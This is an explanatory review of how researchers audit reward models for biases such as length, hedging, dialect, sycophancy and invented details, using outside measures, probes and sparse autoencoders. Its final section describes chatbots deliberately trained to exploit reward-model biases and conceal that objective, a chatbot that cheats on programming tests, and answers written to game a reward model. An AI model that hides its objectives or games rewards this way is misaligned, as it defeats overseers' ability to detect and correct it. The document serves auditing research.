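An auditor can detect a reward model's penalty for hedging by counting hedges, but also needs to know which answers are correct to decide when the penalty is a fault. Ideally, hedging lowers the score of a correct answer and raises the score of an incorrect one.

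### Warmth, reading difficulty and values

Ghate and colleagues also ran EVALUESTEER without describing the user, to find the models' default preferences. They tested the two Skywork reward models and four AI judges. The models generally preferred longer, colder and harder-to-read answers, although one AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred concise ones.

Readability formulas can detect a reward model's preference for difficult text. A preference for warmth is harder to detect, because sentiment word lists don't distinguish kind words from positive ones. A classifier trained on warm and cold answers, or a language model used as an annotator, would be a better choice for measuring warmth.

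The evidence on confidence is less clear. EVALUESTEER says in its discussion that five of the six models leaned toward verbose and assertive answers, but its results section reports a preference for confidence only in GPT-4.1-Mini, an AI judge. This need not contradict the findings of Fein and colleagues, who used questions with a correct answer. EVALUESTEER takes its questions from PRISM, whose raters disliked both firm opinions and evasive answers.

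EVALUESTEER also found that the models leaned toward secular values and self-expression overall, a preference that word lists would probably miss. Each question had two answers that took opposite sides on an item from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The models tended to choose answers that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority. The researchers placed 29% of about 94,000 survey respondents in the group with secular and self-expression values, and 41% in the group with traditional values and a focus on economic and physical security.

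"God is important in my life" and "God is not important in my life" would score almost the same on a list of religious words, so an auditor would need a classifier or a language model to label each answer's position.

When the researchers did describe the user, they included some pairs in which one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. The models favoured the answer that matched the user's style by about 33 percentage points on average, and one of the Skywork models favoured it by 46.6 points. This gives auditors a reason to examine style, where text features work best, but they could describe a model's style preferences well and still miss its preferences about values.

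### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and translated the prompts and answers into AAL using fixed rules that AAL speakers had helped to check. The models' accuracy in matching the recorded preferences fell by an average of 4 percentage points after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

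In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the question was in mainstream English, a reward model correctly ranked the refusal above the answer that gave out the PIN. When the question was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model reversed the ranking.

That question also shows why a word list is a poor tool for detecting dialect. The translation removed "is" and a possessive ending but added no words that would be on a list of AAL vocabulary.

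Mire and colleagues also compared two versions of the same answer to an AAL prompt. All 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher, with Cohen's d between 0.34 and 0.85. Part of this penalty may be for awkward writing, because AAL-speaking students had rated texts translated with the pronunciation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets and their mainstream rewrites, nine models scored AAL higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. But reward models don't usually score tweets without a prompt, so neither test is enough to establish how they would score a natural AAL answer from a chatbot.

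The researchers also used an existing classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAL. On the translated dataset, the correlation between this estimate and the reward ranged from −0.20 to +0.26 across models. Every model scored the mainstream versions higher when the researchers compared matching texts, but an auditor who saw only the correlations might have concluded that some models favoured AAL. The correlations were probably misleading partly because they pooled answers to different prompts, whose scores have different zero points. An auditor can use a dialect classifier to help find the relevant texts, but needs matched pairs to measure the penalty.

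Scoring words in isolation can even give the opposite result. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) applied the one-word method that had revealed differences over agency and communion. Ten reward models scored word pieces that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and pieces that appeared only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect pieces scored 0.55 points higher on average. But the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, so the gap may be due more to how poorly words like "Calculate" answer that question than to dialect.

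Yang also had the models score answers to full reasoning problems. Writing the problem in standard English raised the average score by 0.43 points for algorithm problems but lowered it by 0.14 points for planning problems. This is weak evidence that the preference changes with the task, because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same, and scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable.

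Dialect can also affect apparently neutral measures such as length. Yang found that AAL tweets had about 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard English versions, so an audit that measures length in tokens will count them as slightly longer.

### Sorting the documented biases

Sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues also found in current reward models, is hard to detect from the answer alone. For example, "Yes, that's right" is flattery only if the user is wrong, so an auditor has to compare the answer with both the user's opinion and the facts.

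| Documented preference | Simplest measure that would reveal it | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or shorter answers | Word count | Whether the extra words are useful |
| Bold type and lists | Symbol count | Whether the format suits the request |
| Difficult text | Readability formula | Whether the subject requires it |
| Direct over hedged answers | Word list | Whether the answer is correct |
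| Cold over warm answers | Classifier or language model | Which wording affects the score |
| Mainstream English over AAL | Dialect classifier with matched pairs | Whether awkward translation explains the penalty |
| Secular over traditional values | Language model that labels positions | Whose values should be the standard |
| Agreement with the user | None that uses only the answer | Whether the user is right |

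### An automated search for unexpected biases

All the measures in the table require someone to suspect a bias first. Wang and colleagues instead had language models propose possible biases in Skywork-V2-8B and refine them over several rounds. They chose 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and generated prompts for each. The search works as follows:

1. Six open chatbots answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
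2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that may explain the differences. After merging similar proposals, the program keeps up to 64.
3. GPT-5 mini rewrites answers to add each feature. The reward model scores both versions, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
4. The program keeps the features that best combine a high gain in reward with a low rate of approval from the judge.
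5. A language model writes four variations of each remaining feature, and the program tests them in the same way.

The instructions for the second step don't mention reward models, because if they did, the language model might repeat biases it had read about. The researchers also reverse the scores so that the highest-rewarded answers look like the worst, which encourages the language model to notice their flaws.

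After five rounds of testing, the researchers checked the remaining features on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies. They then removed duplicates and features that people would not consider undesirable. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics, ranging from ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" to describing the mistakes that get people caught when they do something unethical.

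In the final test, on prompts not used in the search, 10 of the 17 candidates passed. To pass, the reward model had to significantly prefer answers with the feature and the judge had to significantly prefer answers without it, for at least two of the three rewriting models. The seven that failed had all passed the previous check, which is a reason for caution about candidates that have passed only that check.

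### Triple spaces and invented details

The search found the preference for triple spaces almost by accident. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling and typing errors as a feature. Later rounds changed the idea step by step:

| Feature | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
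| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that tested only the original proposals would have stopped there. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each of which tested 320 candidates. The version with five rounds did best and the version with one round did worst, but they ran each version only once.

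Triple spaces are easy to count once someone thinks to look for them. But a program that splits text into words usually ignores the number of spaces, so word counts and word lists would give a text the same score with or without triple spaces. A regression on ordinary answers would also have missed this bias, because none of the sampled answers had triple spaces. The preference appeared in most, but not all, of the topics that called for conversational text.

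Wang and colleagues note that some of the features are very unlikely in a chatbot's original answers, so a chatbot trained on these scores might never learn to use triple spaces. The finding still shows that the reward model can respond to something unrelated to quality.

Invented details are a more serious problem. One question about a made-up event asked whether a newspaper had published a correction only on its website. The original answer said the chatbot couldn't provide this information. The rewrite quoted an invented editor-in-chief as saying, "That's false." The search had produced such quotations as a candidate feature, and the researchers suspected a broader pattern. They wrote a new description covering any specific but false details, and told the rewriting models to keep roughly the same length and tone. That description produced the 2.52-point gain in reward, but the judge preference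 was only 15.6%.

No surface count can identify this bias toward invented details, because an invented quotation contains the same kinds of words and punctuation as a real one. Counting names, dates and quotation marks could show that the reward model favours specific details, but such details often make an answer better, and checking whether they are false requires facts from outside the text. Wang and colleagues could recognise the inventions because the events in the questions had never happened. An auditor studying ordinary answers would have to check each claim against a reliable source.

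The researchers compared each original answer with a single rewrite, so unintended changes could affect the result. For example, the invented quotation also lengthened the newspaper answer from 12 words to 20. Using three rewriting models and asking for minimal edits reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. RATE's second rewrite is meant to solve this problem.

### The judge limits the search

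If the AI judge shares one of the reward model's biases, it will rate that bias as a reasonable preference, and the search will discard it. This is a realistic danger because the AI judges in "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did.

The judge can also make a defensible preference look like a bias. One of the 17 candidates was a suggestion that users distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. In reply to a question about whether Tupac is alive, some people would find this patronising and others would find it kind. Wang and colleagues reviewed the candidates by hand and published examples, but didn't ask a panel of people to judge the pairs.

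The search also depends on which answers it starts with. To test whether it could miss a strong bias, the researchers artificially rewarded three simple features, such as bulleted lists, and checked whether the language model proposed them. It proposed a feature most reliably when the feature appeared in some of the sampled answers, rather than in nearly all or none of them. The full search covered only one reward model, and 13 of the 20 topics produced no candidates, so its results aren't a complete list of that model's biases.

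*RewardExplainer* uses human choices in place of the AI judge. It starts with 50 preference pairs and looks for features that might explain the reward model's choices. It keeps a feature only if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the person rejected, and if adding and removing the feature changes the reward as expected. This avoids the biases of an AI judge, but the person chose between two complete answers, so their choice may not reflect their view of the feature being tested. For example, if the feature is a friendly tone, they may have liked the tone but rejected the answer because of a factual error.

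Inverse Constitutional AI was an earlier way to get written principles from existing preference pairs. Wang and colleagues' search goes further by rewriting answers to test each proposal and looking specifically for preferences that the judge rejects.

### How much can a short list leave out?

*From Weights to Words* roughly shows how much a short list of readable features leaves out. For chatbot answers, a language model wrote reasons for choosing each answer in a pair, then condensed the reasons into 15 named dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity, depth and formality. A language model then compared answers on each dimension, and the researchers used the results to find a matching direction in the answers' embeddings, which were vectors of 4,096 numbers.

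Together, the 15 named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation in the differences between embeddings. That was 14.4% of what the best possible 15 directions could capture, which implies a maximum of about 43%, though those directions need not have a meaning that a person could name. The named dimensions also overlapped considerably, which is unsurprising because they include both actionability and practicality.

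The 6% figure describes variation in embeddings, not in reward. An embedding reflects everything the encoder captures about a text, including its topic. The researchers calculated the figure for pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection, so one answer might be about cooking and the other about tax law. Differences in topic would account for much of the variation in the embeddings, but they are irrelevant to a reward model that compares answers to the same prompt. If a reward model scored answers only on conciseness, conciseness could explain all of its choices while accounting for a tiny share of the variation in the embeddings.

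In the paper's studies of 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, ten named dimensions captured about 15% of the variation in the embeddings but predicted people's choices at least as well as the ten directions that captured the most variation. The researchers didn't run this experiment with chatbot answers, so nobody knows how well the 15 dimensions would predict raters' choices or reward scores.

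None of the 15 dimensions on the list covers factual accuracy, certainty or refusals. An auditor who used only this list would have no measure designed to detect the penalty for hedging or the reward for invented details.

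## How do probes and sparse autoencoders read a reward model?

An inside audit can start at the reward head, the final layer that turns the last activations into a score. If h is the vector of 4,096 activations and w is the list of learned weights, then

reward = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

This sum is written w · h. It looks like a regression on text features, with activations in place of the features. The sum gives the reward exactly, while a regression only approximates it, but the activations have no names.

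### Reading a direction and removing it

A property such as hedging rarely has an activation to itself. More often, hedging raises some activations a little and lowers others. A probe can record this pattern as a direction, p, which is a list of 4,096 numbers scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The sum p · h then measures how strongly the pattern is present in an answer. Subtracting that much of the pattern removes it:

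new h = h − (p · h) p

Putting the new activations through the reward head gives

change in reward = −(p · h) × (w · p)

The first factor is how much of the property the answer has, and the second is how much weight the reward head gives to that direction.

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two activations. A direct answer has activations (2, 0), and a hedged version of it has (2, 1). If the weights are (1, −3), the direct answer scores 2 and the hedged one scores −1. The hedging direction is (0, 1), and removing it changes the hedged answer's activations to (2, 0), so both answers score 2. If the weights were (1, 0) instead, a probe would still tell the two answers apart, but both would already score 2, and removing the direction would change nothing. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the reward depends on the property it detects.

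Fein and colleagues used this method to correct the five reward models they had tested for bias. To find the hedging direction, they took the average activations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers stated directly, and scaled the result. About 500 labelled questions per dataset were usually enough. To remove several directions at once, they first made the directions perpendicular to each other so that they wouldn't subtract any overlap twice. The method leaves the reward model's weights unchanged, but it needs the activations, so an auditor can't use it on a reward model whose owner shares only the scores.

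### Length, hedging and position

In their length test, a reward model had to score a correct answer, either concise or padded, above an incorrect one. The table shows how often each model did this before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Padded, before | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
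| Skywork on Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork on Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Three of the newer models became much better at recognising padded correct answers and barely worse at recognising concise ones. The change for Skywork-V2-8B was too small to be statistically significant. The OpenAssistant model ended up slightly below chance on both kinds of answer. Its apparent skill with padded answers had been a preference for length, and it had little other ability to recognise correct answers.

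Removing the hedging direction worked even better. Before the removal, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

The corrected models' preference for direct over hedged answers also depended more on whether they got the question right. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Skywork-V2-8B had almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer, whether or not it could pick out that answer from the wrong ones. After the correction, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% of the time on questions it got wrong. The activations evidently contained some information about how reliable the model's judgement was, but the penalty for hedging had masked it. The pattern was weaker for maths problems, where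 the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B still preferred the direct version 61% of the time on questions it got wrong.

The researchers built the direction from a single hedging phrase, so it might have captured little beyond that phrase. To check, they found 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which answer a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The direction seems to capture hedging more generally, though the difference is modest.

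Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to correct answers and checked which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would favour "high" on questions it could answer and "low" on the others. For the Skywork model on Qwen3 8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the favoured label and the model's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-V2-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Subtracting half as much avoided the drop, so the strength has to be tuned for each model.

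Fein and colleagues also found that when a prompt listed several possible answers, a reward model's accuracy depended on the position of the correct one. Researchers had previously studied this bias in chatbots but not in reward models. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of the OpenAssistant model's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 after the researchers removed the position directions. For Skywork-V2-8B, the standard deviation barely changed, going from 7.6 points to 7.7.

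### Does the correction carry over to other answers?

General performance hardly changed. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% for the original models and 69.3% after the researchers removed several directions together.

The length direction came from maths problems, and its effect on other texts is harder to judge. On RewardBench 2, removing it cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for the OpenAssistant model but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute model. Fein and colleagues interpret this rise as a partial correction, because the Allen Institute model had penalised padding in the maths test. From the correlations alone, an auditor would conclude that the model favoured long answers and that removing the direction strengthened this preference. The correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

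A more relevant test compares answers to the same prompt. The researchers generated 64 answers to each of 807 maths questions and had the reward models pick the best. Removing the length direction cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward within each question from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from the OpenAssistant model. Accuracy for the other four models changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

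For open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new length direction from answers to similar prompts instead of reusing the one from maths. This reduced the average correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. They also tried the curve-fitting method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. It cut the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all the prompts, but the average within prompts was 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction.

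### Why sycophancy is harder to remove

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an option. They first looked at questions the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer to these questions, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. The rate was lowest for the Skywork model on Qwen3 8B and highest for the OpenAssistant model.

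The researchers then removed a direction that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing. On BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, this lowered the Skywork model's rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the rate at which a correct suggestion saved the model from a mistake, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths problems, the Allen Institute model's rate of accepting wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its rate of accepting helpful ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

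An ideal correction would remove agreement only when the user is wrong, but a single direction for agreement can't separate those cases from the rest. Fein and colleagues call biases like this "high-complexity" and biases that a single direction captures fairly well "low-complexity". They checked this division with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains another classifier on what remains. If one direction held all the information, the second classifier's AUC should fall to about 0.5.

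| Property | First classifier's AUC | Second classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Right or wrong suggestion accepted | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Style of particular language models | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The results for hedging fit the theory well, but the rest of the table fits less clearly. Style falls close to 0.5 after one removal, much as position does, even though the researchers class style as complex and position as simple. The sycophancy row is also based on a different comparison from the others, between two kinds of agreement rather than between agreement and disagreement. The low values there help explain why the correction failed, but the test doesn't establish a sharp boundary between simple and complex biases.

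### A preference for some models' style

The style in question is how typical an answer sounds of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured it with ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model assigns a probability to an answer, and dividing the logarithm of that probability by the answer's size in bytes gives an average that doesn't simply grow with length. Commonplace answers are likely under every model, so the researchers subtracted the typical value for the other nine:

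style score for a model = its log-probability per byte − the median for the other nine models

They then correlated the style scores of 4,800 answers with each reward model's scores. The average size of the correlations was about 0.1, but some were larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers more typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Squaring the largest suggests that this style score accounts for about 14% of the variation in the corresponding reward model's rankings.

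The researchers conclude that style contaminates the rewards. Quality is another possible explanation, since answers that sound like a capable model may be better. The correlations also pool 2,400 prompts, so they partly reflect differences between prompts.

These results don't show that reward models consistently favour the style of their own base model. The Skywork model on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.06 with the style of Qwen3 8B and 0.17 with that of Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Skywork model had a slightly negative correlation with its own base model's style. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked answers from different chatbots and found a preference for answers from a reward model's own lineage, which Fein and colleagues describe as slight.

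Lineage matters more in training, where Malik and colleagues found that a mismatched reward model can keep a chatbot from improving. This often happened with the chatbot they trained, Tulu 3 8B, even when they used high-scoring reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to style may partly explain this, but neither team tested the idea.

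The style test needs the probability of every token in an answer. Fein and colleagues couldn't get these probabilities from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so they couldn't test whether reward models prefer those companies' styles, which are common in public preference data.

### An early search for unknown features

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder can turn up features that nobody expected. It rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

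h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + constant

Each f is the learned direction for a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the text. Training makes the sum match the original activations as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the z values at zero.

In an early study of this kind, posted on an online forum in 2024, researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward model had been trained on part of HH-RLHF. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features. Removing each feature individually would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated the features' effects from the model's gradients, which describe how the reward responds to small changes in the activations. They then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual change in reward.

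Many of the features the researchers described looked superficial. Some lowered the reward for web addresses, repeated text or the phrase "I don't know", while others raised it for polite exchanges or for telling users they were right. In one pair, removing the "I don't know" feature raised the chosen answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The researchers also used the features to write answers that exploited the reward model. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a statement about the capital of France raised its score, even though nobody had expressed thanks earlier.

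The features explained only part of these effects. When the researchers removed the features for web addresses, answers containing fake addresses still scored lower than a comparison answer. The study examined only the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest reward gaps, and its reward model was weak. Newer and better-trained reward models may rely less on such crude cues. The researchers also saw features for staying on topic and using correct grammar, so the superficial features don't represent everything the model had learned.

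### SARM: a reward made of named features

The 2024 study added an autoencoder to a finished reward model, and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture could still affect the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* avoids this gap with a design called SARM, in which the score depends on nothing but the features:

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Here M is the number of features. In the largest version, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, M is 65,536, but only the 192 strongest features are active for each answer. If three of them had strengths of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1, they would add 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 to the reward.

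The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama, using about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, which are more likely to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. They then discarded the second half of Llama, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and trained the remaining layers and the feature weights on about 80,000 preference pairs.

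GPT-4o named the features after reading texts that activated them. "Calculations and programming" had a positive weight and "Harmful actions and advice" had a negative one. Both weights seem reasonable, but the names are only approximate. The feature called "Ethical considerations" also responded to a stock closing line inviting further questions. The examples for "Derogatory and offensive" included advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases. A developer who reduced that feature's influence so that the model would penalize rude jokes less might also make it penalize advice on hiding from the police less.

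To test whether the weights offer real control, the researchers picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts in RewardBench 2 rose clearly, while scores for all other answers barely moved. The formula guarantees that changing a weight has no effect on answers where the feature is inactive, and the experiment showed that this feature was seldom active in other answers, including the rejected answers to the same safety prompts.

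The readable design did not make the reward model worse. SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model built on Llama 8B. Replacing the autoencoder's trained weights with random starting weights lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the learned features helped. Stronger reward models have since appeared, led by Skywork-V2-8B at 84.1 in Malik and colleagues' ranking, and nobody has shown that SARM's design can match that score.

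*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged. It selects 128 autoencoder features that are more often active in good answers and 128 that are more often active in bad ones, measures how strongly an answer's activations point in each feature's direction, and trains a small network to turn the 256 numbers into a score. With about 1,000 training examples, it matched or beat most conventional reward models on tests of truthfulness and safety. An ordinary language model's activations apparently contain much of the information needed to predict these preferences. The small network can combine the 256 numbers in complicated ways, so its score is harder to trace to individual features than SARM's.

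### SAFER: testing features through the training data

Shi and colleagues used an autoencoder to find out which features separate safe answers from unsafe ones. They trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety, and then trained an autoencoder on each model's activations. For each feature, they added up its activations over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

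contrast = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all the features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. If h⁺ is 100, h⁻ is 400 and C is 100, the contrast is −0.5, so the feature is much more active in rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated the features with the strongest contrasts for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

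The highest-ranked feature, the one for harmful or discriminatory themes, has a reported contrast of 0.59. A positive contrast means the feature was more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, which is surprising because such content should be more common in rejected answers. The feature may respond to any discussion of these themes, including answers that condemn them.

The researchers next used the 32 features to score the preference pairs. A pair scored high if its chosen answer had much more of the safe features and less of the unsafe ones than its rejected answer. They swapped the labels in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. For comparison, they also swapped labels in pairs picked at random or by the original model's reward gap. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter reward model on two parts of RewardBench.

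| Labels swapped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5%, chosen by reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5%, chosen by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Swapping the labels on pairs chosen with the safety features reduced safety accuracy the most and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary chat. Even swapping 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. The features therefore identify pairs from which a reward model learns about safety.

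They were less useful for improving the data. Deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, while deleting 4% at random raised it to 93.0%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, deleting the lowest-scoring pairs raised accuracy from 94.9% to 96.5%. Differences this small could partly be luck, since accuracy in the smaller model varied by almost two points across random deletions.

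These experiments test what the features reveal about the training data, not whether the original reward model used them to calculate its scores. Testing that would require removing the features from the model's activations. Shi and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a simple text-based one, such as looking for refusals. Movva and colleagues achieved a large change in safety without looking inside a reward model, by swapping labels they had selected using features from text embeddings.

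### ArmoRM's 19 labelled scores

Developers can also name the parts of a reward in advance. ArmoRM, the reward model from one of the RATE tests, calculates 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each is a separate weighted sum of the same 4,096 activations. A small network then sets how much each score counts toward the final reward, based on the prompt.

An informal analysis posted online examined these scores for 1,600 answers from HH-RLHF. Many of the 19 scores rose and fell together, although their labels suggest separate judgements. The correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.77 between complexity and verbosity. Of the 171 pairs, 25 had correlations stronger than 0.7. Some of this overlap may come from pooling answers to different prompts, because a prompt that leads to poor answers could lower many scores at once.

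The scores overlap even though their 19 lists of weights are nearly perpendicular. Scores with perpendicular weights can still be correlated if the activations they use are correlated. For example, if one score has the weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the scores will rise together whenever the two activations do. In ArmoRM, similarity between the weights accounted for only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores were correlated. An auditor therefore has to examine the activations that real answers produce as well as the weights.

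Whether a label seems accurate also depends on the test. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the answer with the higher verbosity score only 39% of the time, and the answer with the higher helpfulness score 43% of the time. Another dataset, HelpSteer2, includes pairs of answers that people rated very differently for verbosity but similarly for other qualities. In those pairs, the more verbose answer had the higher verbosity score 95% of the time. The score measured verbosity well, but the HH-RLHF raters had chosen answers for other reasons. In pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the more helpful answer had the higher helpfulness score only 67% of the time, and several scores with other labels predicted the more helpful answer slightly better.

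## How do outside and inside audits compare?

An auditor may need to find an unsuspected bias, measure a suspected one, show what causes it, predict scores on new prompts, or repair the reward model. Whatever the goal, the auditor's access to the model often determines the method. If the model's owner shares only its scores, the auditor can't use any inside method.

| | Outside audit | Inside audit |
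|---|---|---|
| Access | Texts with scores or raters' choices | Activations or weights, and sometimes the training pairs |
| Cost | A fraction of a cent per rewrite; about $300 per feature for people to judge 100 pairs | From about 500 labelled questions for removing a direction to 2,000 GPU-hours for the costliest method below |
| Typical error | Credits a feature with the effect of something that accompanies it | Gives a direction or internal feature a name that only partly fits |

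Collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct either of these errors.

### Finding a bias nobody suspected

Researchers can test search methods by planting biases and checking which methods find them. Anthropic did this in 2025 with an auditing game, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). It trained a chatbot on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the chatbot to write whatever those biases would reward and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams of people who investigated the chatbot detected the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

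The game tested audits of a chatbot with false beliefs about reward models, not of a reward model. It is still relevant because the auditors had to find odd preferences without a list of candidates. But auditors can question a chatbot about itself, which they can't do with a reward model because it only scores text.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents played the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The keys to winning were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and a search engine for the chatbot's training data. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

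Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built an open copy of the chatbot from Llama 3.3 70B and tried both outside and inside tools on it. One outside technique had the chatbot write the user's next message, and the other had it complete a third-person description of its own strange behaviour. Both techniques revealed the objective before the researchers trained the chatbot to conceal it, but they almost never did afterwards.

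A feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama gave a better clue. It responded when the chatbot exploited a bias, for example by adding a needless decimal place or recommending a film, but it also responded to chemistry and technology terms. The researchers already knew the planted biases when they interpreted the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

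A third approach needs the next-token probabilities of the chatbot and its base model, but no activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) ran both models on ordinary web text. At each position, it listed the tokens whose probability training had raised by the largest factor, then counted how often each token was listed. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish or multilingual text, the top tokens included colour words, which matched a planted bias about answers in Spanish.

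The researchers matched these tokens against a list of the biases, which a real auditor wouldn't have. An auditor who saw "Swift", another programming language, would know where to look, but not that the bias concerned exclamation marks in Swift code. The method also doesn't work directly on an ordinary reward model, which gives a score instead of next-token probabilities.

*AuditBench* compares tools on a wider range of targets. It uses 56 chatbots, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each chatbot and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all outside tools, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts and collected the chatbot's responses. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

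The inside tools helped only with some targets. On chatbots that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On chatbots with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. One reason was that the investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, often misused the evidence. For one chatbot that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions.

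These results don't show which approach is better for reward models. The best outside tools relied on the chatbot generating text, which a reward model can't do. The inside tools may have had an unrealistic advantage, because Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations. If a reward model learns to prefer long answers from tens of thousands of varied pairs, that preference may be much harder to spot.

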